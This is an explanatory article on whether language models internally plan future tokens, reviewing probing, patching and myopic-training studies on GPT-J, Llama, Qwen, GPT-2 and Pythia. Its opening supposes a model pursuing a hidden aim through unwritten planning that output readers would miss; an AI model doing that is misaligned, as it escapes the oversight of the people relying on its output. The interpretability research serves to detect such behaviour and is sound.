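# Do Pretrained Language Models Look Ahead? Internal Planning for Future Tokens and What It Serves

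## What next-token training asks of a model, and how its inside is studied

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Chatbots write whole essays by running such a network repeatedly, adding one piece each time, with no separate planning step. Yet researchers have found traces of words in a network's internal numbers several steps before the network outputs them. The broad name for this is *look-ahead*. Some researchers read it as planning, while others suspect that any network that predicts the next word well will carry hints about later words. Part of the interest comes from AI safety, because a model that planned without writing the plan down could pursue a hidden aim that people reading its output would not notice. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give that worry as one reason for their experiments in *Latent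 Planning Emerges with Scale*.

### How a transformer predicts text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. The list at one position, after a given layer, is the *hidden state* at that position and layer. Researchers also call it the residual stream, because a layer never overwrites it and only adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying these networks, write the update as a sum, leaving out some rescaling:

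new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. At each position, the model forms a "query", compares it with a "key" at that position and every earlier one, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. It then brings in a weighted average of the information at those positions. A mask blocks attention to later positions, so the computation at the fifth token depends only on tokens one to five. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into one score for each token in its vocabulary (a *logit*), and the scores into probabilities.

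A hidden state therefore feeds the prediction at its own position, and attention at every later position can also draw on it. The state at token five may contain information that helps a good deal in predicting token twelve, even if it doesn't help predict token six. The architecture allows this kind of preparation, but training may or may not produce it.

### Next-token loss

Developers train the network on existing text. At each position, training penalizes the model by the *next-token loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows very large as it nears 0. If the model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the losses in natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, which add up to about 4.61.

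That sum is also the penalty for the text as a whole. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the negative logarithm of the left side is the sum of the next-token losses. In the example, the whole text has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the negative logarithm of 0.01 is again 4.61. A model with the lowest possible loss at every position also gives whole texts their correct probabilities. The objection that a system which learns one token at a time must be shortsighted is therefore wrong about the objective, but it may still hold for real models, which have limited size and training.

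Training adjusts the model's weights using the *gradient*, which gives the direction in which a small change lowers the loss most. Attention at a later position uses earlier hidden states, so the loss at token twelve depends partly on what the model computed at token five, and the gradient from token twelve also adjusts that earlier computation. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, identify this gradient from later tokens as the training signal for *pre-caching*, which means computing something now that helps only a later prediction. Their rival explanation, *breadcrumbs*, is that what helps the present prediction also happens to help later ones.

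### Why one article depends on several nouns

Even the prediction of a single token can require an estimate of what follows it. Hanna and Ameisen use the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". Suppose that in the text the model learns from, this sentence ends with *accountant* 60% of the time, *bookkeeper* 30% and *auditor* 10%, always with an article directly before the noun. The next token is then "a" or "an". *Accountant* and *auditor* take "an", so

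P(an) = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and P(a) = 0.3

A model that gives "an" the probability q has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is smallest, at 0.61, when q = 0.7. A model that ignored the nouns and gave "an" only 0.2 because "a" is more common in English would have an average loss of 1.19. The best probability for "an" is the sum of the probabilities of the nouns that could follow it, none of which has been written yet. After "an", *accountant* should then get 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, *auditor* about 0.14, and *bookkeeper* 0.

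The arithmetic determines the best output but not how a network arrives at it. One network might represent the three nouns internally and add up their shares. Another might have stored, from many similar sentences, that "an" follows this wording about 70% of the time, without representing an accountant at all. Both would have the same loss on this sentence, and only examining their internals could tell them apart. The 0.7 also reflects the probabilities of several possible endings, not a choice among them. *Bookkeeper* drops out only when somebody uses the model to generate text and the program picks "an".

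### Teacher forcing, and kinds of model

During training, the model always receives the true earlier text as input, never its own predictions, which is called *teacher forcing*. If the text reads "an accountant" and the model gave "an" a probability of 0.01, it incurs a high loss for the article only at that position. Its input at the next position still contains the correct "an", so it only has to predict the noun. Hanna and Ameisen report a suggestion by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan (2024) that this weakens the pressure to plan, because the training text corrects mistakes that come from not planning. During generation, however, each chosen token goes back into the input, so a badly chosen article stays in the sentence.

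A *base model* has had only next-token training. GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which Wu and colleagues studied, are base models. An *instruction-tuned* model is a base model that its developers have trained further on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to a question where a base model might continue with more questions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own output, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. An early token that leads to a bad ending now lowers the score, because the model continues from its own tokens instead of from a training text. Hanna and Ameisen think that such models may face more pressure to plan, but they did not test this hypothesis.

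Most chatbots have gone through all of these stages, so a sign of planning in a chatbot does not show that next-token training produced it. Tuning also does not always shift results in the same direction. Hanna and Ameisen worked mainly with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When they ran the base versions on two small grammatical tasks, the base versions did better on one and the tuned versions did better on the other. Networks that play board games also differ in how they are trained. Some learn by predicting the moves in recorded games, which is next-token training on a different sort of text, and others learn by being rewarded for winning.

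### Probes

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a given fact from a language model's hidden states. They run the language model on many texts, record the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, label each recording with the fact (say, which token came three positions later), and fit the probe to predict the label. Then they test it on recordings they didn't use for fitting. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results.

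A probe's success shows that the information is available in the hidden state, but not what form it takes. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's 2021 review of the method, lists several things researchers have inferred from good probe performance, including the quality of the representation and the ease of extracting the fact. None of these inferences is obvious. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe names the grammatical category of the current word with 85% accuracy. This may not show that the model represents grammar, because most words have one usual category and the probe may be recognising the word itself. Similarly, a probe that predicts the word after next is not necessarily evidence of look-ahead, because it may be reading only the current word. For example, "once upon" makes "time" a safe guess two tokens on.

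A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from raw information in the hidden state. To guard against this, researchers can keep the probe linear, or compare it with a second probe trained on randomly assigned labels and count only the difference in accuracy as evidence. In an artificial task, Wu and colleagues chose a quantity that a linear probe could not compute from the input, so a successful readout had to come from the model's own computation.

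None of this shows that the model uses the information the probe finds. Later layers may ignore it, or it may be left over from an earlier step. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) constructs a small example in which the hidden state is a label, either 0 or 1, so a probe reads it perfectly. The model gives the first of two answers a score of 0 and the second a score equal to the label minus 2. The second answer's score is therefore always −2 or −1, and the model always picks the first. The label affects the second answer's score, and therefore the probabilities of both answers, but never changes which one the model picks.

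### Interventions: steering and patching

To find out what a hidden state causes, researchers have to change it. *Amnesic probing* finds the direction a probe uses to predict a fact and subtracts that component from the hidden state. If the model's behaviour then gets worse, the information mattered. No change is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the model may still hold a second copy elsewhere.

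*Steering* means adding a direction to the hidden state at some layer while the model runs and observing how the output changes. The direction is often the average hidden state over texts that have some property minus the average over texts that lack it, and the researcher multiplies it by a chosen strength before adding it. A systematic change in the output shows that the rest of the network responds to the direction, but not that the model relies on it without steering. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model may be only one of several ways the model represents the concept. When Hanna and Ameisen steered too hard toward a word, the model sometimes produced it where it made no sense, or produced only that word.

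*Activation patching* uses hidden states that the model itself computed. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the hidden state at a chosen layer and position from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If its output moves toward that of the first, the copied state contained information that affects the output. The method's weak point is the choice of where to patch, since the relevant information may be at another position or at several at once. Copying a whole state also transfers everything in it, so a positive result does not show which part caused the change.

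Hanna and Ameisen found that a probe can predict a feature of a model's answer from a hidden state even when copying that state into another prompt rarely transfers the feature. Zhichen Dong and colleagues (2025) had trained probes to predict features of the answer from the prompt's hidden states, and took success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen used the same method on the opening sentences of 1,000 children's stories. They asked instruction-tuned models to add one sentence that introduces a new animal, kept the cases with the four most common animals, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 at every layer but the first. Hanna and Ameisen then copied the last-token state, at all layers, from one prompt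 into another that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the story switched to the first prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change.

The set-up may explain part of this result. The models always chose their most probable token, so the prompt alone determined the animal, and any state that summarised the prompt would contain clues to it. The models could also still use the earlier tokens of the prompt, which the patch did not change. The choice of animal could therefore be stored somewhere else, or in several places. The experiment does show that a good probe score at one position is poor evidence that the information there determines what comes later.

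### Features and transcoders

Probes and steering start from a concept the researcher already has in mind, while sparse dictionaries are used to look for the units the network itself uses. Single neurons are poor units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *feature* is an interpretable direction in the model's activity. A *sparse autoencoder* is used to search for features by training it to rebuild each hidden state from only a few directions in a very large learned dictionary.

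A *transcoder* applies the idea to a computation instead of a state. It learns to reproduce one MLP's output from its input, using a long list of features, most of which are zero on any given input. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with 163,840 features each. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose probability it raises. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, they can calculate how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the final scores, and draw the result as a graph from input to output. They can then test a label by setting the feature to zero, or to five times its normal value, and adding the resulting change in the transcoder's output to the real MLP's output.

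Transcoders approximate the MLPs they replace, sometimes poorly. Barez and colleagues report that after they replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model, the substitute's top token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. For the graphs, researchers therefore add a correction for each prompt that makes the copy exact on that prompt alone. They also hold the attention weights fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended where it did. This limits the study of look-ahead, which depends heavily on later positions drawing on earlier ones. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness, since training with a different random start often recovers fewer than half of the features. A feature for "starts with S" may also fail to activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature activates instead. A labelled feature is a good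 guess about the network, and interventions on the real model provide the evidence for it.

### Five claims about look-ahead

The phrase "language models plan ahead" can mean several things, and each asks for different evidence. From weak to strong:

1. A probe can decode later words. The present hidden state predicts a token beyond the next one better than a fair baseline does.
2. The model uses this information. Changing it in the hidden state changes the later word.
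3. The model computed it for later use, at some cost to the present prediction or at least with no benefit to it.
4. It shapes the words in between, so that the later word fits when it arrives.
5. It serves an aim other than accurate prediction.

A future token can be decoded from a model's hidden state even if the model has not planned it. Consider a model that always outputs 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. Hanna and Ameisen use a counter of this kind to argue that decodability is too weak a test. A probe trained on the counter's hidden state can learn to predict the number two steps ahead with perfect accuracy, giving 8 when the counter has reached 4. But the counter only adds two to the last number, so it doesn't have to represent 8 before it outputs 6. The probe can succeed by learning that the number two steps ahead is always four more than the current one. Interventions can mislead too. If the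 hidden state at 4 is replaced with one from a run that had reached 10, the counter continues with 12 and 14. This changes the number two steps ahead from 8 to 14, even though the state holds only the current number. An intervention is evidence of look-ahead only if it changes a representation of the future token itself.

Hanna and Ameisen build that requirement into their definition. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a particular word or concept causes the model to output it more than one token later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin as early as the token "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin". That would be forward planning, but it need not involve backward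 planning, because "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was. In the bookkeeping sentence, the article does depend on the noun.

The choice of article also shows that a model can meet a later claim on the list without meeting every earlier one. If a model represents *accountant* in order to choose between "a" and "an", it is fitting its wording to a later word, but the representation also helps it predict the very next token. This case therefore meets the fourth claim but not the third, which requires preparing for later tokens at the expense of the current prediction.

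The fifth claim differs from the others, which are all compatible with a system that only predicts. In the example, an accurate predictor gives "an" a probability of 0.7, while a system with some stake in ending on *accountant* would give "an" a higher probability and accept a higher loss for it. One such deviation would prove little, because models often make ordinary errors. Supporting the claim would require deviations that consistently favor one outcome, in contexts where the model demonstrably has the right frequencies available.

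## Reading later words out of a single hidden state

The easiest of these claims to test is that a probe can decode later words. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested it on GPT-J-6B, a base model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took the hidden state at a single position and tried to recover the next four tokens the model would output. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The model predicts "New" from the state at "in", and they wanted to know whether "York" and "City", which the model predicts only at later positions, can also be recovered from that state.

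### Four ways of decoding GPT-J

Two of the decoders that Pal and colleagues compared are linear probes. One maps the hidden state directly to a score for each of the 50,400 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. The other predicts the final-layer hidden state at the later position, which GPT-J's output step then converts into a token.

The remaining two use a form of activation patching. The researchers ran GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, replaced the hidden state at its last token with the one from the Madison Square Garden sentence, and looked at what the model then predicted. The fixed-prompt version used a generic phrase such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". The learned-prompt version used ten vectors in place of words. The researchers trained these vectors separately for each layer, keeping GPT-J itself unchanged, to bring the patched run's predictions as close as possible to those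 of the original run.

They tested all four on 1,000 positions from the Pile, GPT-J's training data, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched GPT-J's own top-ranked token. For comparison, they also guessed from counts of token pairs in 900,000 documents, and got the second token ahead right 20.1% of the time.

The paper reports layer 14 results separately for short and long tokens. Weighted by how often each kind occurs, accuracy on the second token ahead was about 25% for either linear probe, 20% for the fixed prompts and 49% for the learned prompt. Accuracy fell slowly with distance. The learned prompt did about as well on names of several tokens as elsewhere, or slightly worse, getting 44% of the second tokens right, 42% of the third and 37% of the fourth. It decoded these later tokens best from the middle layers, while the immediate next token was easiest to decode from the last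 layer.

The 49% may overstate how well later words can be read from the hidden state. When the patched run predicted "York", its input already contained the true next token, "New", whereas the linear probes had only the hidden state. The extra token doesn't explain the result by itself, because the fixed prompts had it too and did no better than the pair counts. But a learned prompt might also make GPT-J better at continuing from "New" in general, with little help from the transplanted state. Pal and colleagues don't report running the same learned prompt with a state from an unrelated text, which would measure that effect.

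The patched state also passes through the remaining layers, 14 of them if it goes in at layer 14. A state that held only "Madison Square Garden" and "a place comes next" might be enough for those layers to produce the city. The experiment therefore shows that later layers can derive "York" from the state, but not that the state already represents "York". The linear probes, which don't use those later layers, beat the pair counts by only about five percentage points.

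Pal and colleagues also built a display of the text decoded from each hidden state in a sentence. For "Marty McFly from", the early layers at "from" decoded to place names such as Australia and Boston. A film began to appear around layer 6, and by layer 25 the decoded text was "Back to the Future". At "Marty", before the surname, several layers decoded to a surname ending in "Donough", which is a reasonable but wrong guess from the first name alone.

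### Properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked further ahead than four tokens. They trained probes, small networks with one hidden layer, to predict properties of an entire answer from the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2). The models always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt had exactly one answer.

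| Property of the answer | Task | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Follow an everyday instruction | none (a number) |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | none (a number) |
| Animal | Continue a story with a new animal character | 25% |
| Option chosen | Explain briefly, then pick one of five answers | 20% |
| Whether the answer is correct | Answer a hard multiple-choice question | 50% |
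| Whether the model's stance fits the facts | Discuss a claim, then agree or not | 50% |

Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones for the instruction-tuned models, and positively but less strongly for the base models. On the other four properties, probes beat chance for both kinds of model. Dong and colleagues conclude that next-token training alone produces information about content and correctness, while information about length and structure needs further tuning. However, the tuned models received plain instructions and the base models received a few worked examples to imitate, so the prompts may account for some of the difference.

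The probes also worked, though less well, when the researchers fitted them on one dataset and tested them on another for the same task, for instance with two collections of maths problems. Within a model family, the probes scored higher on larger models. Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them, which worked much less well than probing. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most tuned models did only slightly better.

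The scores are harder to interpret because the researchers got more data by cutting answers off some tokens before the key word and adding the hidden states at the cut to the dataset. The animal is much easier to predict from a state just before it appears than from the state at the end of the prompt, because the story may already have mentioned a burrow or wings. Any score that includes such states therefore overstates how well the key word can be predicted from the prompt alone.

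### Whether the story depends on the decoded state

Hanna and Ameisen's experiment with children's stories gives a cleaner measurement on the animal task, because they probed only the last token of the prompt. They describe their score on the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B as similar to the original result. On the instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, averaged over the four animals) was near 0.6 for the 8B and 32B versions and below 0.5 for the rest, including the 14B version, so the score did not rise consistently with size in this family.

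Their patching test copied every layer, so the next token was certain to be the one the other prompt would have produced, and every later token that attended to the position received the copied information. Even so, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of stories, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30% of cases. Some of the matches may also be due to chance, since a random switch to one of the other three common animals would match a third of the time.

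The patch had a stronger effect on Llama-3 8B, the only model tested by both Hanna and Ameisen and Dong and colleagues, than on the Qwen-3 models, but the effect stayed under 10% in all of them. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the models plan in this task at all, because the words before the animal are so generic. In one story, Mia and her father are polishing their car when "a small, curious fox" runs into the garage. The same words could have introduced a cat or a squirrel, so the model could have written them without choosing a fox in advance.

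Patching worked for Pal and colleagues but mostly failed in the story experiment, probably because the set-ups differed. Pal and colleagues put the state into a prompt with no subject of its own, so nothing competed with it, and looked two to four tokens ahead. In the story experiment, the prompt still contained another opening sentence, and the animal could appear many tokens later. A hidden state that can steer the model on its own can have little influence when the prompt contains competing text.

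### Decoding the coming paragraph

The probes in the story experiment choose among four labels, whereas Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover running text in *Parascopes*. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write a million documents containing about ten million paragraphs. Then they took the hidden states at the blank-line token between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the second paragraph from them.

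One of their methods requires no training. It copies the hidden states at the blank line, from all layers, into a run of the same model with an otherwise empty input, and the model then generates up to 128 tokens. The other method uses a trained linear map to convert the hidden states into a list of 1,024 numbers in the format used by SONAR, an existing system that compresses text into such lists and expands them again. SONAR's decoder then turns the list into the paragraph.

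Pochinkov and colleagues used a separate model to convert the decoded and actual paragraphs into vectors, then scored how closely the vectors' directions matched, with 1 meaning the same direction. On average, a run with an empty input and no copied state scored 0.20, the untrained method 0.43 and the trained one 0.55. When the model rewrote the paragraph with access to the full preceding text, it scored 0.82 rather than 1 because the researchers let it choose its words with some randomness.

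The researchers also gave the model the first few tokens of the real paragraph with no other context. Five tokens brought the score to 0.50, close to what the decoders achieved, which is why they describe the hidden states as worth five or more tokens of future text. This comparison doesn't mean that the information stops after five tokens or that those tokens can be recovered word for word.

A second language model then graded how well subject and detail matched. The trained decoder's output was in a related field or closer for 76% of paragraphs, compared with 43% for the untrained method, 51% for a run given ten real tokens and 4% for the empty run. Both methods mostly lost the details. Moderately specific details matched in 3% of paragraphs for the trained decoder and 15% for the untrained method, compared with 17% for a run given five real tokens and 79% for a full rewrite.

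The empty run is too weak a baseline for the decoders. At a paragraph break, the model has already processed the request and every earlier paragraph, so the hidden state can carry the document's subject. Decoding from a state that recorded only "an article about Mayan architecture" would easily beat a run that starts from nothing. A better baseline would have the document's title or the previous paragraph, but no hidden state.

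The same problem affects the longest-range test, which decoded an outline of the whole document from the state at the end of the prompt. The decoded outline matched the real one at least moderately in subject in 54% of cases and shared at least minimal detail with it in 24%. But the prompts specified the document's title and topics, so much of the subject could be copied from the prompt.

Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when information about the next paragraph appears, using Gemma-2-9B. They generated two-paragraph texts on 20 pairs of unrelated topics and applied the untrained method to each token within ten tokens of the break. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They call the model relatively myopic, since it seems to prepare a paragraph only on reaching it. This may be too strong, because a state copied from the middle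 of a sentence will mostly lead the model to finish that sentence, so the method could miss information about the next paragraph that the state also contained. They acknowledge that failing to decode a plan doesn't show that there is none.

In a related test, researchers prompted the model to write 50 words about cleaning a house and then 50 words about either a kidney disease or monster trucks. They combined layers from the two runs at the paragraph break and found that the layers roughly 60% to 80% of the way through the network had the most causal influence on which subject followed. But the prompt named the second subject, and the model needs that subject at the break to write the next word. The result shows where in the network the subject is present, but the model could produce it without preparing for words beyond the next one.

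### Objections, and what can answer them

A hidden state depends only on the text up to its position, so it cannot contain any information about later words that isn't already in that text. A sufficiently powerful predictor given only the text could match every probe described here. A probe can measure how much of the processing needed to extract that information the model has already done. A decoding result therefore depends heavily on the baseline and the power of the probe.

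A weak baseline can make ordinary predictability look like look-ahead. Counts of word pairs can predict "York" after "New" but don't take the subject of a document into account. Pal and colleagues mention recurrent networks, an older design that also processes text in order, as a stronger baseline, but they did not build one. Their sample also leaned toward easy text, because it included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Within that sample, the learned prompt's accuracy on the second token ahead was 26% where the model's confidence was below 30%, and 95% where it was above 90%. Decoding works best on the most predictable text, where a good baseline would also do best. For whole answers, Dong and colleagues compared their probes only with chance. A reader could guess that a maths problem with many quantities will take many steps to solve, and a small text classifier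 trained only on the prompts would show how accurate such guesses are.

A powerful probe may solve the task itself, but there is reasonable evidence against this for most of the results. Dong and colleagues varied the size of their probes from 1 hidden unit to 1,024 and found that scores stopped improving before 128, and at about 8 for the two properties that concern correctness. The trained decoder in the paragraph experiment is linear, and the untrained one has nothing to fit. The poor results from early layers are weaker evidence. Dong and colleagues found them for length, steps, animals and chosen options, and take them as a sign that the model computes the information in stages. But at the last token of a prompt, the early layers have had little chance to collect information from the other tokens, so scores would rise with depth even if the model were only collecting information from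 the prompt.

A separate objection is that a model may not use what a probe finds, and better baselines or probes cannot answer it. Dong and colleagues say they did not test whether the decoded information influences the answer, and the patching test on their animal task mostly failed. Pochinkov and colleagues also leave open how much their signals influence what the model writes, although their layer test shows that the state at a paragraph break has some effect.

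### What decodability establishes

Pochinkov and colleagues define a model as planning at a given scale if content at that scale can be decoded before the model writes it. Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that counts in twos and their story experiment both weigh against any definition of this kind.

Successful decoding shows that the hidden state contains information about later text that a simple readout can extract, and that at least some of this information goes beyond what pair counts provide. This may be enough for practical uses. Dong and colleagues suggest predicting an answer's length to allocate computing power, or stopping early when a probe predicts that the answer will be wrong. Neither use requires the model itself to rely on the information the probe finds.

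Random sampling also limits what the state at the end of a prompt can contain. Chatbots usually choose among probable tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt may lead to a fox on one run and a rabbit on the next. The hidden states at the end of the prompt are identical in both runs, so they can hold the probabilities of the two animals, as in the case of the accountant and the bookkeeper, but not the choice between them. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by always taking the most probable token, and they propose training probes to predict the whole distribution instead.

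Decoding also cannot show why the information is there. To output "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J already has to work out the city, and the city determines "York" as well. This is the breadcrumbs explanation, and Wu and colleagues concluded from experiments on GPT-2 that most features useful for look-ahead arise this way instead of by pre-caching. Telling the two explanations apart requires changing how the model is trained.

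## Training a model that cannot prepare for later words

Wu and colleagues trained some transformers in the usual way and others with a method that stops later predictions from shaping earlier computation, and compared their losses. If the restricted models predict nearly as well, the ordinary models can't be gaining much from pre-caching (work that helps only later predictions). Breadcrumbs (work that helps the current prediction and happens to help later ones) would then be the better explanation.

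### The part of the gradient that rewards preparation

A transformer uses the same weights at every position. To separate what each position contributes to learning, Wu and colleagues treat the weights as if every position had its own copy, θ₁ to θₙ, and add up the gradients of the copies. With ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, the gradient of the total loss is a double sum:

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

A text with three predictions has six such terms. Three of them, ∂ℓ₁/∂θ₁, ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₂ and ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₃, improve each position's own prediction. The other three, ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁, ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁ and ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₂, link a later loss to an earlier computation. There are no terms in the other direction, because the attention mask keeps later positions from affecting earlier ones.

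The terms with j greater than i reward preparation. Because of them, an update can make the first prediction slightly worse if it improves the second and third by more. Such an update still serves accurate prediction, since the objective is the total loss over all positions.

*Myopic training* leaves these terms out. Attention still reads earlier hidden states, but no gradient flows back into them from later positions, so training does not adjust those states to help later predictions. Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a myopic model under certain conditions, including that the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means it is shaped like a single bowl. Real transformers don't meet this condition, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it produces a myopic model.

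### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

The *myopia gap* is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best normal one. It can't be negative, and the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts that it is small. It depends on the text as well as the architecture, so the same architecture could have a small gap on news articles and a large one on arithmetic.

A myopic model gains some accuracy at each position by ignoring the future, and loses some at later positions because earlier ones did not prepare for them. The gap between it and a normal model can be small because both amounts are small, or because both are large and nearly cancel. In the second case, the normal model gives up a good deal of accuracy at the current position in order to prepare.

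To check for this, Wu and colleagues define the *local myopia bonus*. They take a normally trained model, freeze it, and train a second model that reads the frozen model's earlier hidden states but only has to predict the next token. The bonus is how much lower the second model's loss is, which estimates how much accuracy the normal model loses at the current position by preparing for later ones.

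A model may prepare for later words even when its bonus is near zero. A network with spare capacity can compute something for later without making its present prediction worse. The bonus would then be zero, but the gap could still be large, because myopic training would not have encouraged that computation. The gap is therefore more informative about whether preparation matters.

### A task that requires preparation

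Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparation clearly pays. The network reads a sequence of 64 steps. At step n it receives a random number xₙ and a switch, which is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the right answer is xₙ itself. If it is on, the right answer is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The value sin(10xₙ) may be part of the answer at any of the next ten steps, but never at step n itself. An efficient network would still compute it at step n, in its first layer, and use its second layer to add up the ten values stored at earlier steps. A network that hasn't prepared has to collect ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once.

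They trained small two-layer transformers on this task, using 30 million sequences per run. The score is an error measure divided by p, and a model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

At p = 1 the myopic model did no better than always answering zero. More surprisingly, normal training taught the network to compute the sines even at p = 0.01. The network rarely uses a given sine at that setting, because the chance that the switch stays off for all of the next ten steps is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

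Linear probe results for the normal models fit the efficient method. After the first layer, the hidden state at step n contained sin(10xₙ) but none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, a probe could also read the ten earlier sines, and all ten lay along a single direction, as they would if the network stored their sum. The probes could not have computed the sines, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship. In the myopic models, the pattern looked more like a crude computation of all the sines at the step where they were needed.

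The experiment shows that ordinary gradient training can produce pre-caching. It gives little evidence of how common pre-caching is in language, because Wu and colleagues designed the task so that the sine would be useless at the first position where the network could compute it.

Wu and colleagues also tested multiplication, a less artificial task. They trained a network with GPT-2's architecture on products of numbers with up to eight digits, writing the digits in reverse order and padding them with zeros. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, the normal model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. To test whether the padding itself was useful, they trained on numbers of up to five digits, padded to a length of either five or ten. With the longer padding, the normal model's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers rose to 99%, while the myopic model's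 fell from 39% to 5%. Predicting the next zero is trivial, so the normal model apparently used those positions to work on the product, which myopic training does not encourage. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra zeros also made it harder for the myopic model's attention to find the right digits.

### GPT-2 and Pythia on ordinary text

In their language experiments, Wu and colleagues trained base models from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a dataset of web text. The models used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design, and the researchers cut each passage to 64 tokens.

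| Model | Next-token loss |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Local myopic (reads the normal model's earlier states) | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier states | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gave the actual next token about 11% less probability on (geometric) average. The model without access to earlier states has to predict from the current token alone. Compared with that model, access to context lowers the loss by 2.05 with normal training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so the myopic model gets about 94% of the benefit without being trained to prepare for later tokens. The local myopia bonus is only 0.02. The gap and the bonus both support the breadcrumbs hypothesis for a model of this size.

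On a sample of text from books, the myopic model predicted better than the normal one at the start of a passage but soon fell behind. At the start, there is little context to draw on, and the myopic model can use all its capacity to predict the next token. If its later disadvantage comes from missing preparation and grows with the amount of earlier text, the gap might be larger in passages of thousands of tokens than it was under the 64-token limit.

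An average over all tokens can also hide large effects on a few. An average gap of 0.12 could come from a small gap on every token, or from a gap of 2.4 on 5% of tokens and none on the rest. Words that depend on preparation, such as the last word of a rhyme or the result of a calculation, may well be rare in web text.

To test the effect of model size, the researchers used eight Pythia base models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From the 70-million-parameter model upward, the gap grew with model size. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest of these models.

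The Pythia results are weaker evidence than the GPT-2 experiment because the models were not trained from scratch. Wu and colleagues had too little data to do that for the larger models, so they took the normally trained Pythia models and trained them further on 10 million 64-token passages, either normally or myopically. The starting models had already learned whatever pre-caching normal training produces. Myopic training stops rewarding these features but doesn't directly remove them, so some may have survived and made the gap look smaller than it is. But a myopic model that has lost them may need more training to find substitutes, which would make the gap look larger.

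The training settings also changed with model size. The smallest model trained on batches of 512 passages for about 20,000 updates, while the largest trained on batches of 64 for about 156,000 updates at a lower learning rate. The normal and myopic runs at each size used the same settings, so comparing them is fair, but part of the gap's growth with size could come from the change in settings.

Wu and colleagues also compared the two parts of the gradient at successive stages of Pythia-410M's original training. The part from each position's own loss was consistently larger than the part from losses at later positions. So training rewards preparation throughout, but the immediate prediction influences the weights more.

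### Giving the two jobs separate places

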